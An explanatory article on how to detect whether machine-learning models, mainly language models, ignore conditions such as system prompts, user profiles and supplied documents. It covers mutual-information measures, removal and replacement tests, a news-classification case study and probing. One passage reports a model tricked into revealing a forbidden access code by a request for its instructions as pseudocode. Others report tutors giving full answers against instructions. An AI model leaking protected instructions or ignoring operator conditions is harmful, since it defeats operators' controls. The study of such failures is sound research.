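# When trained models ignore the information meant to steer them

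## What it means for a model to ignore its condition

A conditional model is a machine-learning model with two kinds of input, a main input that it has to respond to and a condition that ought to change the response. A prescribing system might take a patient's symptoms as its main input and the patient's medical history as its condition. A chatbot takes a user's question as its main input and the operator's standing instructions as its condition. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) write the general form as f(x; θ(c)) in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a review of such models across statistics and machine learning. The condition c determines the parameters θ(c) of the function that the model applies to the main input x. If a model ignores its condition, θ(c) is the same for every c, so every patient or user gets the same function.

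Suppose a teacher sets up a tutoring model to give one pupil hints and another pupil full answers. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) used blunt instructions of this kind, with "Do NOT give the final answer" in one prompt and "Provide the full solution" in another. If both pupils type the same algebra question and get the same worked solution, the model has ignored its condition. Each reply is a correct and fluent answer to the question, so a marker who saw only one of them might have no reason to object.

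AI tutors in real classrooms work from instructions of this kind. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the tutoring company Eedi, software filled in a prompt template for each pupil. A predicted quiz score below 50% added the line "Use brief, simple language", and a score of 80% or more added "Help with more advanced concepts". The template ended with "Do not give the student the answer." A tutor that ignores this last line and does what language models tend to do will mostly give the solution. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that more than half of a model's replies to students gave a complete solution and another 40.3% gave a detailed explanation, while hints, prompts and minimal replies together made up under 5%.

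### How a condition enters a model

The condition can take several forms, and they reach the model by different routes.

- A system prompt is text that an operator puts before the user's message. It reaches the model in the same stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models read.
- A user profile may sit as text beside the question, or it may take the form of a latent variable, a list of numbers that one network infers from the user's past behaviour and passes to another.
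- A supplied document, such as a web page that a search tool has fetched, goes into the prompt next to the question it should help to answer.
- A rubric (a scoring guide) or a constitution (a written set of principles) usually goes into the prompt of a model whose job is to grade outputs.
- A steering vector involves no text. While the model runs, the operator adds a fixed direction to its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *PIVOT* (2026) uses such vectors to push a tutoring model towards hints, reflective questions or direct explanation.
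- A robot instruction, such as "pick up the red cup", passes through a text encoder, and the network combines the result with the camera image to choose the next movement.

### Complete ignoring

Write x for the main input, c for the condition and y for the output. A model assigns a probability to each possible output, p(y|x,c). It ignores the condition completely when

p(y|x,c) = p(y|x)

for every output, main input and condition. Here p(y|x) is the average of the model's output distributions over all the conditions that might accompany x. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, gave this definition for models that learn new tasks from a few examples, where the examples are the condition, and named the failure complete memorization.

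Conditional mutual information turns the yes-or-no definition into a quantity. It rests on entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits; one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the main input is known, and H(Y|X,C) is what remains once the condition is known too. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

I(Y;C|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C)

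Conditional mutual information measures how much knowing the condition reduces uncertainty about the output when the main input is already known. A model ignores its condition completely when the output and the condition are independent given the main input. This is exactly when the conditional mutual information is zero, a standard result that *Tensor Network Moral Graph Recovery of Discrete Probability Distributions* (2026) derives.

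Suppose half the tutor's pupils have the hint instruction and half have the full-answer instruction, independently of what they ask, and we record only whether each reply is a hint or a solution. If the tutor always follows the instruction, hints and solutions are equally common overall, but we can predict each reply's type with certainty from the instruction, so the instruction gives 1 bit of information about the reply type. If the tutor always gives the solution, the instruction gives 0 bits. If it always gives solutions when instructed to, but gives hints only 30% of the time when instructed to give hints, the instruction gives about 0.17 bits.

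Ordinary usage logs can understate how much a model uses its condition. *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) includes the basic bound that conditional mutual information can never exceed H(C|X), the uncertainty about the condition given the main input. If every pupil with the hint instruction is a beginner and writes like one, the question reveals the instruction and H(C|X) is zero. Even a tutor that follows the instruction perfectly then scores zero on those logs. To learn whether the model uses the condition, someone has to vary it while holding the main input fixed.

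A low score is not necessarily a defect, either. Yin and colleagues say the harm arises when the condition carries much more information about the correct output than about the model's output. In their example, the prescribing system can memorise its training patients, ignore their medical histories and still prescribe accurately for them. For a new patient whose history matters, it does no better than a system that was never given medical histories.

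### Why ignoring is usually partial

Most real models resemble the tutor at 0.17 bits. They respond to the condition only in some cases, only to some parts of it, or less than it calls for. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, language models that label a user's request safe or unsafe according to a written policy. On a multilingual test set, new policies called for changes to more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed 5% on average.

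They explain this as competition between the condition and what the model learned in training. In another experiment, they gave the judges short explanations of terms in the requests. Verdicts flipped about twice as often for requests about recent slang and events as for requests that depended on regional knowledge. Most of the slang and events were too new to be in the judges' training data, while the judges already had most of the regional knowledge. Verdicts also flipped more often for requests with rarer words. The same model can therefore use a condition when it has little else to go on and ignore it when training left a firm expectation, so showing that a model uses its prompt in one case is weak evidence that it will in others.

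A model can also use only some parts of its condition. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) took 75 moments from sessions with an equation-solving tutor and prompted three 2024 models with one kind of information removed at a time: the pupil's correct steps, the errors, the suggested next step, the hints already shown, or the skills involved. The replies showed no statistically significant change in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and information. The exception was Llama 3 70B, whose replies shifted when the pupil's errors were removed. The test compared each shift with the distances between randomly re-paired replies, many of them to different problems, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The result suggests that the models used the pupil information only weakly, but it doesn't show that they ignored it completely.

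### Four cases that look alike

Getting the same reply after swapping the condition doesn't show whether anything went wrong, or what it was. There are four possible explanations.

In plain ignoring, the condition has no effect on the output. The tutor has learned to map algebra questions to solutions, and replacing the instruction about hints with any other text would not change its answers.

Second, a model may read the condition but be influenced more by something else, often its parametric knowledge, meaning what it has stored in its weights. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests for this by asking each question twice, once with a document that contains the answer and once with a copy minimally edited to remove the key information. The model should answer the first time and decline the second. A correct answer the second time suggests that it came from memory. In other cases,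 the model's written reasoning shows that it read the condition. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, describe a model whose system prompt forbade it to reveal an access code. When the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode, the model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, but then printed the code.

Misunderstanding also differs from ignoring, because the condition still shapes the output, through a wrong reading. Kariyappa and Suh group reasoning that omits a relevant instruction with reasoning that misstates it, but only omission fits plain ignoring. Alloula and colleagues ruled out misunderstanding for their judges by replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" while keeping the policy's definitions. The judges then made more than twice as many of the changes that the altered policies required. They could evidently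 apply the definitions, so the obstacle was the notion of safety they had learned in training.

Last, the model may be right to give the same answer because the condition is irrelevant to the question. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) sorts pairs of stored preference and user request by whether the preference should dominate the reply, support it or stay out of it. For instance, a taste for music with a strong rhythm should stay out of the reply when the user wants something to fall asleep to. People recognised the cases where the preference should stay out 86% of the time, while four language models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. Using a condition where it does not belong is the opposite failure, called over-conditioning. In an example from *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a hotel recommendation brings up the user's past interest in facial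 surgery. A test that counted every unchanged answer as a fault would reward over-conditioning.

### Change in the wrong direction

Conditional mutual information measures how much the output depends on the condition, but not whether the output is what the condition calls for. A tutor that gives solutions to the pupil who should get hints, and vice versa, scores the full 1 bit, the same as the obedient tutor, because its output depends entirely on the instruction. Conditioning faithfulness is a stricter notion, defined as the degree to which the output changes with the condition in the way the condition calls for. Sensitivity, which is change of any kind, is necessary for faithfulness wherever the condition matters, but far from sufficient.

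*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures this distinction in text rewriting. It places each text at a point in a space whose axes are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A request such as "make this harder to read" defines an arrow from the original text to the text the user wants. The model's error has a part along the arrow, where it moved the text too far or not far enough (miscalibration), and a part at right angles to it, where it changed things the user hadn't asked about (side effects). When asked for harder text with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make the text more formal as well. Its median side-effect score was 0.718, the best in its family, on a scale where 0 means none of the movement was unrequested and 1 means all of it was.

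Models also react to meaningless conditions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on each of four benchmarks. After correction for sampling noise, its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of up to 4.9 points, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions in one benchmark.

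A change in a model's output can be both small and aimless. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, asked Mistral-7B to predict how demographic groups answer survey questions, then replaced the whole group identity in the prompt. The predictions moved by less than 2% of their error, and they did not move consistently towards the new group's real answers. A test that checked only whether the output changed would have counted this as a success.

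### How developers train these models

Whether a model uses its condition depends largely on its training. Language models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the data. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Many robot models learn similarly, by predicting what a human demonstrator did next.

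Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model produces outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Chang and colleagues, for example, rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for producing text close to what the user had asked for, using only the difficulty and formality axes. Its average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, though side effects remained.

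For most requests, no formula can score a response, so developers train a reward model to do it. They collect people's judgements about which of two responses is better, and train the reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. Its scores then serve as the reward for training another model. A reward model is itself a conditional model, because a good score depends on the request and on any rubric that comes with it. If it ignores the rubric, every model trained on its scores will have the same fault.

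At every stage the loss or reward ordinarily attaches to the output, whatever information the model used to get there.

### Why the failure is quiet

On a test of 1,000 questions where the condition changes the right answer for 100 of them, a model that ignores the condition but is otherwise perfect scores at least 90%. If its default answer is also correct under the condition in half of those 100 cases, it scores 95%, and the missing five points are easy to attribute to hard questions or noisy labels. Yao and colleagues describe the same effect in ordinary statistics, where a single model fitted to data dominated by one group follows that group, and its overall fit hides how poorly it fits the minority.

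Alloula and colleagues ran the safety judges with the standard policy in the prompt and again with no policy. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.02, because the policy largely agreed with what the judges had learned in training. Accuracy fell only under the altered policies, by up to 0.15. An operator who wrote a careful policy and saw the judge score well against human labels could not have told from that score whether the policy had any effect.

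Scoring replies one at a time also hides the problem. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) replayed 150 moments when chemistry students were stuck. A tutor with no special instruction gave the answer directly in 50.7% of its replies. A tutor told not to do this asked a follow-up question every time. Each question would pass a check for withholding the answer, but the tutor made the same move whatever kind of trouble the student was in. The researchers also analysed real sessions, in which follow-up questions helped less the longer a student stayed stuck, while addressing the student's error helped more.

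## How to test whether outputs depend on the condition

You can't tell from a single reply whether the condition mattered, so a test has to compare replies to the same main input under different conditions. A complete check of the tutor that should give one pupil hints and another full answers has five steps.

1. Choose questions on which a hint and a solution would clearly differ.
2. Delete the instruction and see whether the replies change (the removal test).
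3. Put another pupil's instruction in its place (the replacement test).
4. Give an instruction that goes against the tutor's default behaviour and see which prevails (the conflict test).
5. Train a second tutor that never receives instructions, and see whether the first does any better (the no-condition comparator).

Training a second model costs far more than editing prompts, but it can overturn what the other tests seemed to show.

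These tests are needed even when a model predicts accurately. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) studied models that predict sequences of choices generated by a known process. When rewards were altered, neural models that predicted well could still respond differently from the true process, and a simpler model that predicted less well could match its response more closely.

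### Choosing the cases

Machine translation has the longest record of such tests, which show why the choice of test cases matters. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, trained systems to translate talks from English. The main input was one sentence and the condition was the text before it. A system may need that earlier text to translate a word like "it", which becomes *er*, *sie* or *es* in German depending on the gender of the noun it stands for. In an ordinary set of talks, such pronouns made up 0.4% of the tokens. A system that never saw earlier sentences scored 62 on these pronouns (F1, a measure of agreement with the reference translation), and one that did scored 60. On ContraPro, a test set built around these pronouns, the scores were 39 and 48, a difference that did not show up in the ordinary talks.

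Testers can find such cases by looking for words that become much more probable when the context is added to the model's input. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) did this for 14 language pairs and then sorted the words by hand. Besides pronouns, the list included polite forms of address, verb forms and words that English omits but the other language requires. The same search would work for a system prompt or a user profile. It finds only cases where some model already uses the condition, so testers should also write cases directly from what the condition requires.

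The main input also must not reveal the condition. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of personalised dialogue, user profiles helped less once the conversation had revealed what the user wanted. A test on long, informative conversations could therefore make a profile look useless to a model that would rely on it in the first exchange. Including some cases where the answer should stay the same when the condition changes also helps catch over-conditioning.

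### The removal test and CXMI

If deleting the condition changes none of the outputs on cases where it should matter, the model ignored the condition on those cases. A change is harder to interpret, because the condition may have steered the output, or the model may work badly without something that was always present in training.

Outputs can also stay the same while the probabilities behind them shift. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, introduced a measure of this shift called conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI). It builds on cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct outputs. For each correct output, take the probability q that the model gives it and compute −log₂ q; the cross-entropy is the average over the test set, in bits. CXMI is the cross-entropy without the context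 minus the cross-entropy with it:

CXMI = H_q(Y|X) − H_q(Y|X,C)

Here H_q is the cross-entropy under the model q, and X, C and Y are the main input, the condition and the correct output. Suppose the next correct token has a probability of 0.5 when the model sees the context and 0.4 when it does not. The context then contributes log₂(0.5/0.4), or about 0.32 bits. If the context had lowered the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, it would have contributed −1 bit. CXMI is the sum of these contributions over each example's tokens, averaged over all the test examples.

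Unlike conditional mutual information, CXMI can be negative, because it scores the model against the correct output rather than only measuring whether the output varies. The tutor that did the opposite of its instructions scored 1 bit of conditional mutual information, but its CXMI would be well below zero. CXMI is also an average, so opposite effects can cancel out. If the context adds one bit on half the examples and takes one away on the other half, CXMI is zero even though the model reacts every time. Checking the values for individual examples as well as the mean reveals these effects.

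In principle, two different models could supply the two terms, one trained with context and one without. Fernandes and colleagues advise against it. Two models can differ in architecture, training or random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training), and any of these could produce a gap that has nothing to do with context. They trained a single model and varied the number of context sentences at random, so that it learned to translate with or without them. With both terms from that model, the context is the only thing that changes. Most of the gain came from the first context sentence, and a stronger, pretrained model barely used earlier sentences in the source language at all. (The same work proposed a remedy, context-aware word dropout, which hides words of the current sentence during training.)

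CXMI is weak evidence of which of two models uses context more. Mohammed and Niculae point out that models of different sizes learn different probability distributions, so they compare only the sign of CXMI. CXMI also agrees only moderately with direct tests. For German pronouns, Fernandes and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.37 between its value on each pronoun and whether the context had corrected a wrong choice.

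### The replacement test

A replacement test keeps a condition in place but changes its content. It can therefore detect a model that needs some text in the slot but behaves the same whatever the text is.

In *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied translation systems that read the preceding sentence through a separate network, the context encoder. They trained one version with the real preceding sentence, one with randomly chosen words and one with the same fixed sentence every time. On Chinese-to-English talks, a system with no context scored 18.0 BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. The version with real context scored 19.4, and the versions with random words and the fixed sentence both scored 19.5. Someone who compared only the first two scores would have attributed the 1.4-point gain to the context.

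Li and colleagues concluded that the extra input acts as noise that stops a model from fitting a small training set too closely. When they trained with more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, the score rose to 19.7 without context and 20.0 with real context. Later work also found that the choice of context made little difference, but questioned the noise explanation. In *A Case Study on Context Encoding* (2023), pronoun translation stayed good with random context, but an analysis of the encoder's representations suggested that the encoder might not be producing noise. *A Case Study on Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation with Multi-Task Learning* (2024) reported a model that largely ignored which context it got, and changed the architecture to force the model to use the context.

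A drop in score after the context is replaced can also mislead. Mohammed and Niculae gave two English-to-German systems random tokens in place of the earlier text. A system with separate context encoders scored 23.7 BLEU with either the correct context or random tokens, so it made no visible use of the context. A system that reads the context and the current sentence as one string fell from 23.3 to 20.2, which they take as evidence that it uses the correct context. But it scored 23.4 with no context, so the correct context had not improved BLEU, and the random tokens caused the whole drop. Better evidence that this system uses context is its accuracy at choosing the correct pronoun on ContraPro, which rose from 45% without context to 58% with it.

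A wrong condition harms outputs often enough that it should never be the only comparison. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examined this inside language models and found that a coherent but irrelevant sentence can reduce the model's direct support for the correct answer, as well as promote wrong ones. A tester should run the right condition, a wrong one and none at all. If the model samples its replies at random, the tester should also run the right condition twice to see how much the replies vary by chance.

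Often outputs depend partly on the condition's content and partly on the mere presence of a condition. In *UXBench Pro*, replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of the shift that the true profile had produced. The remaining 43% occurred with any profile text.

### The conflict test

A conflict test uses a condition that calls for something the model would not otherwise do. For supplied documents, this is usually a text that contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, such as one that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Researchers usually count an answer as correct if it exactly matches the one in the document, as in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025). If the model answers "Paris", it has relied on its parametric knowledge instead of the document.

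A conflict test can reveal that a condition has only a weak effect, which is hidden when the condition and the model's default agree. Alloula and colleagues ran such a test when they gave their safety judges altered policies, and they found a failure that accuracy under the standard policy could not show. Passing a conflict test shows that the condition can override the default when the two clash openly, but not whether a mild preference in a user profile would have any effect.

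Before treating a failure as a defect, the tester has to decide whether the supplied information should override what the model learned in training. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of how language models use supplied text, tests relevant, conflicting and irrelevant documents separately. On one of its datasets, models with stronger memory of the facts did worse with conflicting documents (a correlation of −0.44) and better with irrelevant ones. Models tuned to follow instructions also did worse with the conflicting documents in that dataset, perhaps because they are more critical of unreliable information. Resisting a false document may be good behaviour, but an operator who instructs a model to give hints plainly wants it to follow the instruction.

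### The no-condition comparator

The tests so far change the input to a single trained model. Another test is to train a separate model without the condition and compare the two, which shows how much the condition helps.

*How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) makes the case for comparing a model with one trained without the condition, using tests in which a model answers questions about a passage. Kaushik and Lipton kept each model's architecture but trained it on data with scrambled passages, so that only the question carried information. On one of the bAbI tasks, a set of simple artificial puzzles, the question-only model scored 91% and the full model 93%. On filling in missing verbs in children's stories, the question-only model did better, scoring 55.7% to the full model's 52.5%. Other datasets did require the passage. On SQuAD, where the answer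 is a stretch of text from the passage, the question-only model had an F1 score of 4 and the full model 79.

When a comparator trained without the condition does as well as the full model, the data may not require the condition, or the full model may have failed to learn how to use it. Only well-chosen cases can distinguish these explanations, so choosing the cases comes first. The comparator must also be a good model. The no-context system of Li and colleagues looked much worse than it should have until they gave it enough dropout. In robotics, the comparator is a policy trained on camera images with no instruction.

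A model can fail this comparison even when its output depends heavily on the condition. Some video recommenders learn separate weights for each user, on the theory that one person chooses by the music and another by the topic. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, rebuilt six such designs and compared each with a system that used the same weights for everybody. On a dataset of about 27,000 users, giving people each other's weights lowered one design's ranking accuracy by 4.6 points, so it would have passed a replacement test for personalisation. But even with each user's own weights, it scored 0.7 points lower than the system with shared weights.

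Swapping the personal weights hurt performance because the design computed them from the same internal description of the user that it used to predict which videos the user would like. The swap therefore disturbed a pathway that carried much more information than the user's taste in music or topics. When Zheng and colleagues gave the weights a separate description of the user, the drop in performance from swapping shrank to 0.02 points, and the design still did worse than shared weights. None of the six designs beat shared weights on every dataset and measure.

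### A worked case: news articles and their authors' histories

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested a single system using removal, replacement and a comparator. The system assigns each news article to one of 15 categories. The users are the articles' authors, and the condition is the user's history, which consists of six other articles by the same author. A trainable network compresses this history into eight vectors and feeds them to a language model whose weights stay fixed. The researchers trained the system with three random seeds and tested it on 1,605 articles from 323 users. Always guessing the most common category would score 47.6%.

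| History the model receives | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Synthetic, from other users' articles, matched on labels | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without history | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, hidden only at evaluation | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Hiding the history at evaluation lowered the model's performance by 4.8 points, while a model trained without history scored only 2.3 points below the first model with its history available (the differences here come from unrounded figures). The first model had received a history with every training example, so it had never needed to classify an article alone. The model trained without history had to, and it learned to get more out of the article itself. Hiding the history therefore measures how much this particular model relies on it, which is about twice what the history adds.

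This result also qualifies the advice to take both terms of CXMI from one model. The advice is sound if the model's training included examples without the condition, as it did for Fernandes and colleagues. Otherwise the term without context is computed on inputs unlike the training data, and CXMI will overstate how much the context helps. This problem affects general-purpose language models less because they are often used without a profile. When Romanova and colleagues pasted the histories as text into the prompt of an untrained model, accuracy was 66.2% with the user's own history and 60.7% with none.

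The random swap caused the largest loss, 10.1 points. This put the score 7.9 points below that of the model trained without history, so the loss reflects harm from a misleading history more than the missing benefit of the right one.

Swapping in a random user's history also changes both the person and, usually, the subjects covered. To see how much the subjects mattered, the researchers reduced each history to six category labels with no article text. The gap between the user's own labels and a random user's was 8.7 points, or 86% of the gap for full histories. The history also helped only on articles whose category appeared in it. Compared with hiding the history, showing it raised accuracy by 9.7 points on those 850 articles and lowered it by 0.7 points on the other 755.

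The researchers then made the replacements increasingly similar to the original. When they paired each user with another whose articles were close in content, the loss shrank from 10.1 points to 3.6. Next they assembled synthetic histories from other people's articles, matching the category at each position and keeping the content as close as possible to the original. The loss fell to 0.9 points. Each synthetic history drew on nearly six people on average, so it had no single author whose habits the model could have learned. The model mostly uses the mix of subjects. The remaining 0.9 points might reflect something individual to the author, or just that a real history is more coherent than an assembled one.

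Swapping only part of a profile can wrongly suggest that the model ignores the profile. Replacing one or two of the six articles never changed accuracy by more than about half a point, even when the replacements came from a random user. The probability of the correct answer is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replaced a single record in a profile with another user's record of similar content, relevance, length and date. The profile's benefit, measured as the gain in log-probability per token of the correct answer, fell from 0.041 to 0.024. Swapping the whole profile reduced it to 0.005. Their method also credits a record for being specific to the user only if the whole profile works better than no profile, which guards against the error that Zheng and colleagues describe.

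Replacing a user's profile with a similar user's can reduce accuracy more than replacing it with a less similar one. Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025), in *PRIME*, built a system that predicts which reply will change a Reddit user's mind, then replaced each user's profile with others at four levels of similarity. Accuracy fell most with the most similar user and partly recovered with less similar ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a similar profile leads the system to apply the wrong preferences with confidence, while a very different one has little influence. The swap also replaced model weights fitted to each user, and the test had only 133 questions from 41 people, so the results are only loosely comparable with those of the news study. They are still a reason to test several degrees of similarity.

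### Users the model has never seen

All 323 users in the news study had earlier articles in the training data. A model could do well on them by learning what each user's articles tend to be about and using the history only to recognise the user. Romanova and colleagues therefore split the users into two halves, trained on one half at a time and tested on both.

For users seen in training, the user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points. For unseen users, the advantage was only 0.65 points (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 2.2). The advantage over a hidden history also shrank, from 3.7 points to 0.8. But a random swap still lowered performance by 7.9 points for unseen users. Someone who ran only the random-swap test would have reported strong personalisation for new users, even though the evidence for any was inconclusive.

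Another experiment fits the idea that histories can work as labels that identify users. The researchers replaced each user's history with that of a similar user and kept the same replacement throughout training. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost as good as with the real histories. When they then gave this system the users' own histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The system may have learned to recognise the replacement histories or learned their typical content; the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a replacement test has to swap conditions after training, because a model can learn any fixed swap made before it.

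In a small trial on movie tagging, also with unseen users, removal and replacement gave different results. Accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. The removal test alone would suggest that personal history adds almost five points, but other users' histories gave nearly the same accuracy. This trial used one seed and had no trained comparator, so part of the five-point difference may again arise because the model is unfamiliar with a gap in the input.

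### Format errors and noise

Before interpreting any of these differences, a tester should check that the scoring program reads the outputs correctly. Romanova and colleagues compared two ways of feeding the history to the model. One method scored 73.0% and the other 83.75% with a program that did not check whether each output was a valid label. After they fixed the program, the first score rose to 77.5% and the second did not change, so misread outputs had accounted for more than 40% of the apparent gap.

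A condition can also change the format of an answer without changing its substance. When the researchers pasted users' histories into a prompt that asked for a product rating, the average error rose from 0.745 stars to 1.032, mostly because fewer replies contained a number (90%, down from 97%). Among usable ratings, the error hardly changed. Reporting the rate of valid outputs under each condition makes such cases easy to spot.

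A one-point difference between two separately trained models is weak evidence, because training noise alone can produce it. One model in the news study scored 74.5% and then 73.5% when the researchers retrained it with the same seed, because the computation was not exactly repeatable. The 2.3-point gain over the comparator is stronger evidence, since it was 2.1, 2.1 and 2.6 points for the three seeds.

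The 0.9-point advantage over the label-matched histories is less certain. The researchers computed a confidence interval with the bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random resamples of the data. They resampled seeds and users, keeping each user's questions together because those questions are not independent evidence. The interval ran from 0.1 to 1.8, which excludes zero. But three seeds allow only ten different resamples of seeds, so the researchers also computed an interval from the variation between seeds. That interval ran from −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero.

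Results for individual users need even more caution. With about five test articles each, the top tenth of users appeared to account for half of the total effect of a random swap. The researchers redrew every user's results from a common pool, which removes any real difference between users. The effect looked almost equally concentrated (0.758 on an index of inequality, compared with 0.761 in the real data).

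A finding of no effect needs checking, because the test may have been too weak to detect one. Zheng and colleagues planted artificial preferences of four strengths in their data. Swapping users' weights reduced performance more as the preferences got stronger, from 0.35 points to 3.0, so their test could detect a personal signal when one existed. Someone testing a system prompt could check their test by adding an instruction that the model is known to follow.

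### How to read the results

The table assumes cases where the condition should change the answer, valid outputs and differences larger than the noise.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Removal, replacement and conflict all leave the output unchanged | The model ignores the condition on these cases |
| Removal lowers the score, but a wrong condition does as well as the right one | The model needs something in the slot, and its content makes no difference |
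| A random replacement hurts, but a closely matched one does not | The model uses shared content such as topic, with no sign that it uses anything individual |
| Replacement hurts, but the model does no better than the comparator | The output depends on the condition, but the condition brings no benefit |
| The advantage disappears for users outside the training data | The model may only be recognising users it already knows |
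| Replacement changes the output, but the default prevails in a conflict | The condition has some influence, but less than what the model learned in training |
| The right condition beats both the comparator and close replacements, including for new users | The model makes real use of what the condition says |

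## How to look for an unused condition inside a model

Two tutor models may both give full solutions regardless of their instructions, but for different reasons. In tutor A, information about the instruction never reaches the part of the computation that determines the reply. In tutor B, it does and makes a hint more likely, but a stronger habit from training outweighs it and produces the full solution. Tests that remove or replace the instruction and compare only the final replies give the same result for both. Someone with access to the model's weights can try to tell them apart by reading or changing its activations as it runs.

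Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of activations for each token and updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the MLP then processes each token's list separately. The list at the last position determines the next token. An instruction at the start of the prompt can therefore affect the reply only if attention brings information about it to the last position, directly or through the tokens in between.

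### Reading the condition with a probe

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from a model's activations. Probing the tutor takes four steps.

1. Run it on several hundred questions, each once with the hint instruction and once with the full-answer instruction.
2. Record the activations h at one layer, at the last token of the prompt.
3. Using some of the questions, fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the hint instruction and negative for the other.
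4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining questions, then repeat for other layers.

The token position matters because a probe on the instruction's own tokens will recover the instruction in any model. At the last token, the probe's accuracy should be near 50% for tutor A and high for tutor B.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports errors that resemble tutor B's. The prompts assigned values to two keys, such as "apple" and "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked for the first value. When Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong value with 256 tokens of filler, a probe on its last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The paper describes this gap with the ratio I(V;Y)/I(V;H), where V is the correct value, H the activations and Y the model's choice. The ratio is 1 if the choice reflects all the information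 about V in the activations, and 0 if it reflects none.

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. The probe might learn the task by itself, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes control tasks that check for this by randomising the labels. The property may also be easy to recover from almost any processing of the input. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), probes for a geometric property scored 0.72 to 0.74 on trained models, but still scored 0.68 to 0.69 on models with random weights.

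A failed probe is not conclusive either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes directions in activation space that changed a model's answers even though standard readout methods could not recover those answers from them.

### Changing the activations

A probe only observes the model, so testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. In activation patching, the tester runs the tutoring model with the hint instruction and saves its activations at some layer. The tester then runs the model on the same question with the full-answer instruction, replacing the activations at that layer with the saved ones. If the reply becomes a hint, the saved activations contained information about the instruction, and later layers used it.

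*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) used this method to find where a model switches between using a supplied text and using knowledge stored in its weights. Each prompt combined a false statement ("Paris is in England"), a question ("Where is Paris?") and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely on it alone. The paper's score, pair accuracy, counts this example as correct only if the model answers "France" under the first instruction and "England" under the second.

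After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on this task, patching the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16, at the last token only, was enough to switch its answer from one source to the other. The answer from the text became likely only after layer 24, which suggests that the earlier layers determine which source to use and later layers retrieve the answer.

Next they looked for a single direction in layer 16 that encodes this choice. Call it u, a vector of length 1. Let h_s be the activations under one instruction and h_t those under the other. The intervention replaces only the part of h_t that lies along u:

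h̃ = h_t + (u·h_s − u·h_t)u

They kept the model's weights fixed and trained u so that this swap would produce the answer belonging to the other instruction. They could then delete the instruction from the prompt and set the value along u by hand, using 6 to make the model answer from the text and −6 to make it answer from memory. With this method, pair accuracy was 83%, compared with 95% for the same model with written instructions.

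The direction also worked in models without the fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 73% with the value set by hand, far above its score with written instructions. The base model, which has had no instruction training, also beat its written-instruction score when the prompt included ten worked examples, but it scored 0% without them. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B each had its own direction, which transferred in the same way.

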